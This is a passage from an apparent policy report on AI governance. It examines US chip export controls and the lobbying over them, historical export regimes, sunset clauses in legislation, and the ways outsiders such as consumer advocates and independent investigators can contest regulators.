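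They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, progress could jump. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay would provide more time, and companies could improve the standard later.

Companies would have different reasons to keep such a limit. Those behind the leader could catch up while the leader waited, and those best at reinforcement learning would lose the least. The leader would have the strongest reason to abandon it. So as long as the limit is voluntary, erosion seems a bigger danger than entrenchment. Given Kaplan's objection about gaming, any version of the limit would also need independent auditors.

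### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department can change chip controls without a vote in Congress, and it has done so repeatedly.

| Date | What the government did | Main reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China | Fear of military use |
| October 2023 | Widened the limits | Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the first ones |
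| January 2025 | Issued a "diffusion" rule restricting chip exports to most countries | Smuggling and use through third countries |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Concern that the H20 was still useful for advanced AI |
| May 2025 | Dropped the diffusion rule before companies had to comply | Objections from industry and foreign governments |
| August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue |
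| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | China suspended limits on rare-earth exports |
| January 2026 | Allowed sales of the stronger H200 case by case | President Trump had approved them in return for a 25% share |

The Commerce Department tightened the controls again in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

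Whether these changes show adaptability depends on what prompted them. The 2023 revision was adaptive because officials had learned that the first limits didn't work and corrected them. The government suspended the rule on subsidiaries as part of a bargain. A blacklisted company could evade the controls through a subsidiary as easily after the suspension as before, but the government had obtained something else it wanted.

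The administration defended the H20 decision by arguing that cutting China off would push Chinese customers towards domestic chips. This is a serious argument about whether the control works, but it doesn't explain the 15% payment. American law bars the government from charging a fee to consider an export licence, and a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a sale safer if it endangers national security.

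### Who lines up on each side

Nvidia and AMD lose sales under the export controls and have lobbied hardest against them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got Congress to leave the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes a similar campaign in September 2026 against the chip provisions in the next defence bill.

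Cloud companies support or oppose rules depending on whom they restrict. Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule, which would have limited where it could build data centres. But Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy scarce chips before Chinese customers could. American export controls help American AI developers by leaving their Chinese rivals with fewer chips. They also help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, because they keep its strongest competitor out of much of its home market. Security officials generally favour tight controls for reasons unrelated to sales.

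The revenue share gives the government a reason to favour sales. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200 chips in China, the Treasury would collect $2.5 billion, while the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls had a budget of about $190 million in 2024. This conflict of interest is mostly theoretical for now because, according to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

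### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is close to putting some of the controls into law. As of December 4, 2026, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes what each measure would do.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would restrict Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
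- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The AI OVERWATCH Act entered the Senate defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing immediately called the chip measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that the measures' prospects improved after news that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The last important endorsement came on December 3 from the chairman of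 the Senate Banking Committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Huang testified to that committee the same day. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let him put profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had followed the rules. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive. A company with that much access to the president can bargain more easily over a department's rules than over a statute.

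Lobbyists have still affected the details. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of that act a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to require security measures. It also allows "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Nvidia has announced that cloud companies abroad must install its own software, which can track chips for government audits. If the department accepted that software as compliance, Nvidia would gain from a tracking rule that rival chipmakers had to meet another way.

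A statute is harder to trade away than a department's rule, but also harder to update. An earlier defence act, passed in 1997, required companies to give advance notice before exporting computers above a set speed to countries including China and Russia. The president could raise the limit only after giving Congress 180 days to review the change. Ordinary computers soon approached the limit, and in 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop model as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress cut the review period to 60 days the following year.

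### CoCom and its replacement

The United States and its allies ran a much larger system of controls during the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses that members agreed not to sell freely to communist countries. To make an exception, a member needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could veto a European sale.

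CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members argued constantly. European governments wanted more trade and won big cuts to the lists of restricted goods in 1954. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter controls that applied to China. Some companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress later punished both companies.

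Foreign supply weakened some of the controls before the Cold War ended. In 1989 the Commerce Department found that the Soviet bloc could buy comparable personal computers from countries outside CoCom, and it lifted export controls on such machines over the Pentagon's objections. CoCom itself ended because the threat changed. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, members began to see its successor states as customers and possible partners. Exporters wanted those markets, and Russia didn't want to join a new system while the old one still treated it as the enemy. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994.

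This is weak evidence for entrenchment. The officials who ran CoCom had jobs to lose, but few companies made money from its restrictions and many lost sales. Olson's logic would predict that CoCom would end quickly once the security argument for it was gone.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with Russia among its 33 founding members. Members agree on common lists of items to control, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Changing the lists still requires every member's consent. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this rule to block many updates, so the United States and its allies have separately introduced new controls on chipmaking equipment. The consensus rule has made the lists hard to change even though no industry is defending them.

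### The loosening of encryption rules

The American government regulated strong encryption as a weapon until the 1990s. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could easily export products with secret keys only 40 bits long, which allow about a trillion possibilities. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI worried that criminals would use encryption.

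Faster computers made the 40-bit limit obsolete. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers. By January 1997 a student at Berkeley could break one in three and a half hours. The government offered to allow 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possibilities, if companies promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

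Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American companies couldn't export. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. Software companies, banks and civil liberties groups wanted the export rules relaxed, and more than 250 members of the House sponsored a bill to do so. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls on source code violated free speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

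The export controls on encryption ended because foreign supply had made them ineffective and they hurt a broad coalition. The threat had not changed, since criminals and foreign governments still had messages worth reading. Security agencies had delayed the change for years, but they had few commercial allies. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could force a connection to use it. It remained because engineers had never removed it, not because a lobby had defended it.

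### Whether those conditions hold for AI chips

The biggest difference between chip controls and the encryption rules is foreign supply. A few programmers could write strong encryption anywhere, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and only ASML sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Huawei makes AI chips without those machines, but with more difficulty and in smaller numbers. The MATCH Act is an attempt to preserve those limits. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it is slower and more expensive than copying software. AI models are easier to copy than chips, so controls on models, such as the June order against Anthropic, are more like the encryption rules.

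Industry pressure is strong but divided. The software companies of the 1990s could present themselves as a united American industry losing sales to foreigners. Nvidia makes the same argument, but American developers and some cloud companies benefit from at least some of the restrictions, and senators of both parties now distrust it.

The threat also has not changed in the way that ended CoCom. The United States and China remain rivals, and AI has become more useful for cyberattacks since 2022. The reason for the chip controls still stands, so the 2025 deals look more like erosion of the controls than a justified rollback.

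The reason for banning chip sales to China would disappear if Huawei could supply China with enough comparable chips. A ban would then do little to hold back Chinese AI, and would mostly reduce Nvidia's sales. American developers might still defend it if it raised their rivals' costs even slightly, and cloud companies might defend any rule that gave them first access to chips. CoCom had no commercial defenders like these when it closed.

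## Sunset clauses

If American developers came to defend a chip ban that no longer worked, its critics would have to pass a new law to end it. With a sunset clause, the ban would expire unless its defenders passed a law to keep it. Sunsets are therefore an obvious remedy for entrenchment, though they can also end rules that are still needed. The federal AI draft of June 2026 gave most of its frontier rules only three years.

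### How an expiry date changes the odds

An American law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and so does its repeal. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts a debate in the first Congress about a tax on imports. Elbridge Gerry warned that if the tax had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. James Madison proposed an end date and won.

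Suppose each of the three agrees to a proposal half the time, independently of the others. All three then agree in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases. A permanent rule therefore survives 87.5% of repeal attempts, but the same rule would survive only 12.5% of the time if it needed renewal. Support for the rule is the same in both cases, but renewal requires its supporters, rather than its opponents, to win all three approvals.

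Real legislatures renew most of what comes up for expiry. The same parties and voters influence all three bodies, so their decisions aren't independent, and all three approved the rule in the first place. By the renewal date, companies have spent money on complying, and the groups that profit from the rule have had years to organise. A legislator who dislikes part of the rule may prefer renewing it with changes to losing it entirely. Congress can also attach a renewal to a budget bill that it has to pass anyway.

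If each body were 96% likely to approve, renewal would succeed about 88% of the time. A good rule that needed renewing every three years would then have only about a 54% chance of surviving five renewals.

### What state reviews have removed

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single law from a general sunset law, which requires regular review and renewal of many agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 36 states had one by the early 1980s.

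*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) counts the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. The states eliminated 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%. Ohio accounts for most of them because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states eliminated about 11%.

| State | Reviews | Eliminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
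| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Six other states | 55 | 3 | 5% |

These figures don't show how many of the 104 would have disappeared anyway. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed in 1982 that states had used sunset laws to abolish only trivial regulations, which they would have repealed anyway. Abolishing a board also may not end its work. Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave its work to a committee of the nursing board.

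Baugus and Bose expected legislators to use reviews mainly to extract donations and favours from the professions concerned. They found little sign of this, but they tested it only indirectly, by checking whether the reviewing committees were unusually partisan and included legislative leaders. They did not examine who gave money to whom. They concluded that reviews mostly help legislators bargain with the governor. A legislature can seldom credibly threaten to defund a whole department over one board, but it can threaten to let that board expire.

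Texas once abolished its dental licensing board under a sunset clause but later brought it back. The board's next review is due in 2033.

### How Texas does it

Texas has the best-known system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, with a permanent staff. Each agency first writes a self-evaluation. The staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report that begins with whether the state still needs the agency. The commission holds a hearing and votes on recommendations, which go to the legislature as a bill. If no bill passes, the agency closes, with up to a year to wind up its business. A renewal usually lasts 12 years.

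According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes (7%) and consolidated another 54 (9%). Changes to surviving agencies are much more common, and since 2001 the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for new laws.

Some of those changes removed barriers to work. In two recent sessions Texas eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, which more than 100,000 people and businesses held. This is impressive because states rarely repeal occupational licences, though most of the 68 were minor, such as those for guard dog trainers. After a review of alcohol laws that had barely changed since 1935, Texas also cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. But it kept the general rule that brewers sell through separate distributors,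 which distributors have defended for decades.

The commission also credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on the commission. These are its own estimates, and some are forecasts. The latest $135 million depends on the prison department placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes more quickly, which the staff expect to save $147 million.

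The most prominent recent closure was that of the Texas Lottery Commission, which the reviewers had criticised for playing a passive role in critical functions. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass the commission's renewal bill. Texas could let the commission expire because it could move the work to another department, which took over the lottery. The lottery itself will expire in 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

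### Claims about growth and regulation

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much bigger claim for sunset laws in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt puts the average gain at about 27% of a state's output per person, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60% for laws that require agency reviews.

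The study applies a method called difference-in-differences to state data from 1963 to 2022. It measures how much output per head changed in states that adopted a sunset law, then subtracts the change over the same years in states that hadn't. The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is doubtful for the late 1970s, when many of these laws passed, because high oil prices were enriching Texas, Louisiana and Alaska, which all adopted sunset laws. There were also few states left for comparison, because so many adopted the laws within a few years.

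The estimate is also too large to believe. A gain of 27% in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the normal American rate. It is hard to see how closing a few small boards could do that. Baugus and Bose cite a study by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when states without a good match are excluded, and that the effect is negative for some groups of adopters.

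Both researchers have an interest in the result. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that had already promoted such laws in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which sells governments software for reviewing their regulations. The study may still be right, and other economists can check it because its data and code are public.

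The study's best evidence for putting expiry dates on rules as well as agencies comes from Tennessee. Since 1991, the state's new administrative rules have expired within about a year unless the legislature renews them. The study compares Tennessee with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match it before the change, and finds a gain of about $3,000 per person. That estimate is more plausible than $9,000, but a single state's growth can have many causes.

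The narrower claim that sunsets reduce the amount of regulation has better support. Sobel and Dove's *State Regulatory Review* compared review procedures across all 50 states. The John Locke Foundation reports that it found little evidence that the choice of reviewing body matters. A later version of the study, from 2016, calls sunset provisions "the single most important policy" for reducing regulation, as quoted in The Maine Wire (2022). However, states whose voters dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunsets. Having fewer rules also isn't necessarily better, and the important question for AI safety is whether the useful ones survive.

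### The case for temporary law, and the lobbying it invites

Gersen thinks temporary law suits newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about a risk when it is new, so their first attempt is more likely to be wrong, and an expiry date lets them use what they have since learned. The public may also overestimate a danger just after a frightening event. With a temporary law, Congress can act while people are afraid and decide whether to make the rule permanent once they are calmer. Lobbyists who know they will need legislators' votes again also have more reason to tell them the truth.

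All of this applies to AI, but Gersen also identifies two problems. First, legislators may ignore the evidence when it arrives. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Second, companies may do as little as possible to comply with a costly rule if they expect it to lapse. The rule will then look less useful than it would have if it were permanent, and legislators may let it expire for that reason.

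The oldest objection to sunset clauses is that they invite lobbying. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that each approaching deadline would bring negotiation, lobbying and instability. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has since argued that legislators can use sunset deadlines to extract concessions from groups that want a policy renewed.

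Expiry dates also make a privilege less valuable, so a group has less reason to fight for it in the first place. If a privilege is worth v a year and a dollar next year is worth δ today, a permanent privilege is worth

v / (1 − δ)

and one that lasts three years is worth

v × (1 + δ + δ²)

If a privilege brings in $20 million a year (v) and the annual discount factor (δ) is 0.9, it is worth $200 million if permanent and about $54 million if it expires after three years. But the group has to defend the temporary privilege every three years. If lobbying raised the chance of renewal from 50% to 90%, the group could justify spending up to about $22 million on it each time, counting only the next term. A sunset therefore spreads lobbying over time and may not reduce the total.

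In the United States, the FDA's authority to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times since the fees began in 1992, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with industry groups over how much the companies will pay and how quickly it will review their drugs. It consults patients and consumer groups separately. Congress then receives a largely finished deal, which in 2022 it approved on the last possible day.

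Congress can't easily refuse to renew the fees, because they pay for most of the drug review programme and the agency would have to lay off reviewers without them. The expiry date therefore poses little threat to the programme, but it gives the industry a regular chance to bargain with its regulator. Some of what the industry won may have made approved drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

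Renewal has also strengthened the FDA. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, Congress used the renewal bill to let the agency require further safety studies and new warnings for drugs already on sale. If the fee law had been permanent, reformers would have had no renewal bill to attach these changes to. AI testing institutes could face the same mixture of bargaining and reform if Congress funded them with temporary fees.

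### When useful laws lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. Industry and many members of both parties wanted to keep it, and hardly anyone thought it had outlived its purpose, but it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it about six weeks later in the bill that ended the shutdown, then extended it for short periods. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* attributes the delay in passing a long-term renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

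A chemical security programme did worse. It required high-risk plants to guard against terrorists who might steal or release dangerous chemicals. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. The Senate was about to leave for its summer break and could act in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, so the programme expired, and Congress still hadn't restored it two years later. A rule can therefore be far more popular than the coin-toss example suggests and still fail to win renewal.

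Organised opponents can also wait for a deadline. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Polls in 2004 found that most Americans wanted to keep the ban, but the gun lobby opposed it and Congress let it lapse. As Olson's theory would predict, a small group with a strong interest defeated a large one with a weaker interest. A permanent ban would have been much harder to repeal, because the gun lobby would have needed the support of both chambers and the president. A rule that protects millions of people from a dangerous AI model would be similarly vulnerable if it had to be renewed.

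Some lapses have been sensible. A 1978 law provided for independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Congress renewed it several times but let it expire in 1999, after these investigations had damaged presidents of both parties. Neither party's leaders needed to campaign for repeal. Sunsets are meant to work this way, but no industry depended on this law for its income.

### Do expiry dates help a bill pass?

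Sponsors often accept an expiry date to win over opponents, who suffer less from a temporary law and get a second chance to defeat it. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Of the bills with some time limit, 13% became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. But the two kinds of bill may differ in other ways, since many routine spending bills have time limits.

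*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested the idea in an experiment on 1,639 American adults. Each person read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The experiment randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It also varied whether the law was permanent, would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

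In one experiment, expiry dates didn't increase support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were paid online volunteers rather than legislators, and the sample was too small to give reliable results for each political group separately. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a sunset clause will reliably win over opponents of AI regulation, and sponsors who add one could put a good law at risk of lapsing while gaining few votes.

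### Three-year terms in the AI bills

The June 2026 draft had a sunset on nearly every major part of its frontier regime. DLA Piper lists three-year limits on the disclosure duties, the audits and the preemption of state laws. Roll Call reports that the powers of CAISI, the federal testing institute, would also have ended after three years. The protection for whistleblowers had no time limit.

A three-year sunset would have left little time to learn whether the audits worked. If CAISI took a year to license the first verifiers, they could complete at most four six-monthly rounds before the law expired. Congress would need to start debating renewal after two or three rounds. Verifiers would hesitate to build secure laboratories for a market that might soon disappear. CAISI would be the best source of evidence about the scheme, but it would also be trying to keep its own powers.

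Supporters and opponents of regulation would each have something to lose if Congress did nothing.

| What Congress renews | Result |
|---|---|
| Duties and preemption | The federal system continues |
| Neither | Federal duties end and state laws apply again |
| Preemption only | Federal duties end and states still can't regulate model development |
| Duties only | Developers face federal duties and state laws |

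Developers who want light regulation would like Congress to renew only the preemption, while advocates of strict rules would like it to renew only the duties. Each side could probably block the other's proposal, leaving them to choose between renewing both and renewing neither. If Congress did nothing, developers would again face the laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with any others that states had added. Most large developers would rather have one national law, so safety advocates could demand the duties in return for the preemption.

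This advantage would depend on the states remaining ready to enforce their laws. After three years without enforcement, New York's new office could have lost its staff and the fees that pay for them. Other states would have had little reason to write laws they couldn't enforce. A return to state regulation would then be a weaker threat, and developers could hold out for lighter duties.

Developers might also be much stronger by the time of the renewal. In the earlier example of Callander's argument, an industry that doubles every year becomes able to block new laws after three years and four months. Congress could renew a three-year law just before that point but would be too late to renew a four-year one. The figures are invented, but they show why a longer term, which would produce better evidence, could also make renewal harder. But developers are not united. OpenAI supports independent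 audits, while the industry group NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

The sponsors didn't keep all of these terms, since the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date for audits. Erosion is less likely as a result, because opponents would need to repeal the audits rather than wait for them to lapse. But the licensed verifiers would also get a permanent market, which increases the risk of entrenchment.

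### Where a sunset makes sense

Sunset clauses have worked best where someone conducts a review before the deadline. In Texas, a commission's staff do this, and the legislature sees their findings before it votes. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that 12 states had given up such reviews, partly because of their cost and intensive lobbying by the groups concerned. Congress has no equivalent of the Texas commission, so an AI law with an expiry date should fund an independent evaluation and require it at least a year before the deadline.

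The threat of expiry also has to be believable. Texas could let its lottery commission close because another department could run the lottery, whereas Congress can hardly let drug reviews stop. Legislators can make expiry less disruptive by specifying in the law what happens next. If an AI verification scheme lapsed, for example, developers could fall back on a simpler yearly audit. Opponents of the scheme then couldn't end all outside checks by blocking one vote.

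Another option is to make expiry depend on evidence. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, would tie the survival of major regulations to later reviews of their costs and benefits. In a version Underhill and Ayres describe, a law continues automatically if an evaluation finds that it works, which would protect a successful rule from a deadlocked Congress. AI rules are difficult to evaluate this way because a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may show no visible benefit for years. An evaluator could instead check whether audits were finding serious flaws and whether developers were fixing them.

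It also matters which provisions expire. Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* argues that automatic expiry can overcome the incentive of officials and interest groups to keep old regulations. This is a good reason to put end dates on provisions that benefit an organised group, such as preemption, an antitrust exemption or the verifiers' protection from lawsuits. The group will notice the deadline and argue for renewal, and Congress can ask for something in return. But a duty to report dangerous incidents burdens a few companies and benefits everyone else. If it expired, the companies would have good reason to block its renewal, and few members of the public would know there had been a deadline.

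## Contestability: who can challenge the regulator

A sunset clause forces legislators to decide by a set date whether to renew a rule, but they will decide badly if nobody has shown them how the rule is working. Contestability lets outsiders raise a problem at any time and make the regulator answer. Outsiders can only do this if they can get evidence and someone pays for the work.

### Public comment and court review

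An American agency making a binding rule normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, consider them and explain its final choice. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence.

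Courts can review the repeal of a rule in the same way. In 1981 the federal car safety agency dropped a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts. Insurers, who pay for injuries, sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not justified the change, and the government issued a new requirement the next year. Court review can prevent the erosion of rules as well as entrenchment, if someone with money has a reason to sue. The legal scholar Matthew Wansley argues that laws strengthening rival interest groups have led to rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change that powerful industries had blocked.

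The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer, as Revesz (2025) recounts in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. This would make an AI regulator with a vaguely worded statute easier to defeat in court, and frontier developers could afford to sue.

Businesses have had more success with public comments than other groups. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. That influence grew as businesses' share of the commenters rose. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found a similar imbalance in White House reviews of more than 1,500 rules. A rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied,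 but not if only public interest groups had. These findings don't prove capture, because businesses may have pointed out real mistakes. Other groups can do better by working together. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

Companies don't seem to be overwhelming officials with evidence on AI. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. All kinds of organisation commonly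 cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

Outsiders do bring evidence to AI policymaking, but the study can't show whether officials use it, because many of the proposals haven't led to regulation. Counting citations may also understate what companies contribute. A developer can describe tests of its own unreleased model without citing anything, and officials may find that more useful than citations to papers. Tran and colleagues also summarise Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency didn't change the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

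### A funded opponent inside the process

People who comment on a proposal see only what the agency has published, often after it has made its main choices. In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed bringing in a public interest group earlier. The group would get all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with companies, and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court.

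When an inspector deals with the same firm for years, the firm may admit faults early and the inspector may offer advice instead of a fine. But a long relationship also makes corrupt bargains easier to keep, as in Martimort's model. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion discourages both the corruption and the useful cooperation. A third party can expose a corrupt bargain without ending the relationship between inspector and firm. In the earlier example with $100 million at stake, an outsider with a 50% chance of finding the same evidence would halve the value of the agency's silence, and the largest credible favour would fall from about $82 million to $41 million.

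Companies might then try to capture the group instead. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place, but *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they still don't take interest groups' subtle influence seriously enough. In AI, few groups know enough about frontier models to do the job, and some of the safety movement's donors have invested in Anthropic. The group's staff would also need security clearances to see the results of weapons-related tests.

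American states have tried a version of this with public money. Since the 1970s, 33 of them have created consumer advocates, mainly to argue for customers when a state commission decides how much an electricity company may charge. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026) describes the two bodies as sharing responsibility for protecting customers. The advocate sees the company's evidence, hires experts, contests the company's claims at hearings and can appeal the commission's decision in court.

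*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major price reviews of American electricity companies from 1980 to 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. This cut the average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. An advocate's office typically had a budget of only $1 million to $2 million in 2009, less than the amount customers saved. But that saving came from shareholders, so it was not a net gain to society.

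A case from Illinois shows how an advocate can change a decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11% return. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower one. The commission allowed 10.045%, below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

This is better evidence than most research on regulatory design, because Fremeth and colleagues followed states over time and adjusted for lasting differences between them. However, fuel costs had tended to rise more in the states that created advocates, and statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effect of the advocates from the effect of fuel costs. Price reviews also suit an advocate unusually well, because they happen regularly and both sides are arguing about a number.

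Advocates can themselves be a means of entrenchment. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates' offices when they were less sure of re-election, which suggests they wanted to protect their policies from the next government. These offices can also be weakened or abolished. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had dismantled its office, but RMI's *Public advocate* cites state senators who said Georgia had removed its office because of budget cuts in 2008. A recent bill to restore it didn't pass.

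Governments can help outsiders more cheaply by publishing data. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 made "citizen audits" of banks possible. Regulators published data on each bank's lending, which community groups used to judge whether the bank was serving their area. The groups could then object when the bank asked for permission to merge. AI regulators could similarly publish audit findings in a standard form, so researchers can compare developers and notice if an auditor never finds anything wrong.

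### Investigators who don't regulate

An agency that investigates its own decisions has a reason to judge itself leniently. In transport, the United States separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules or fine anyone. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because its investigators might need to criticise the department. The department must respond to each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal.

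In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for holds of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to require these systems among the causes, and the FAA required them in 1998.

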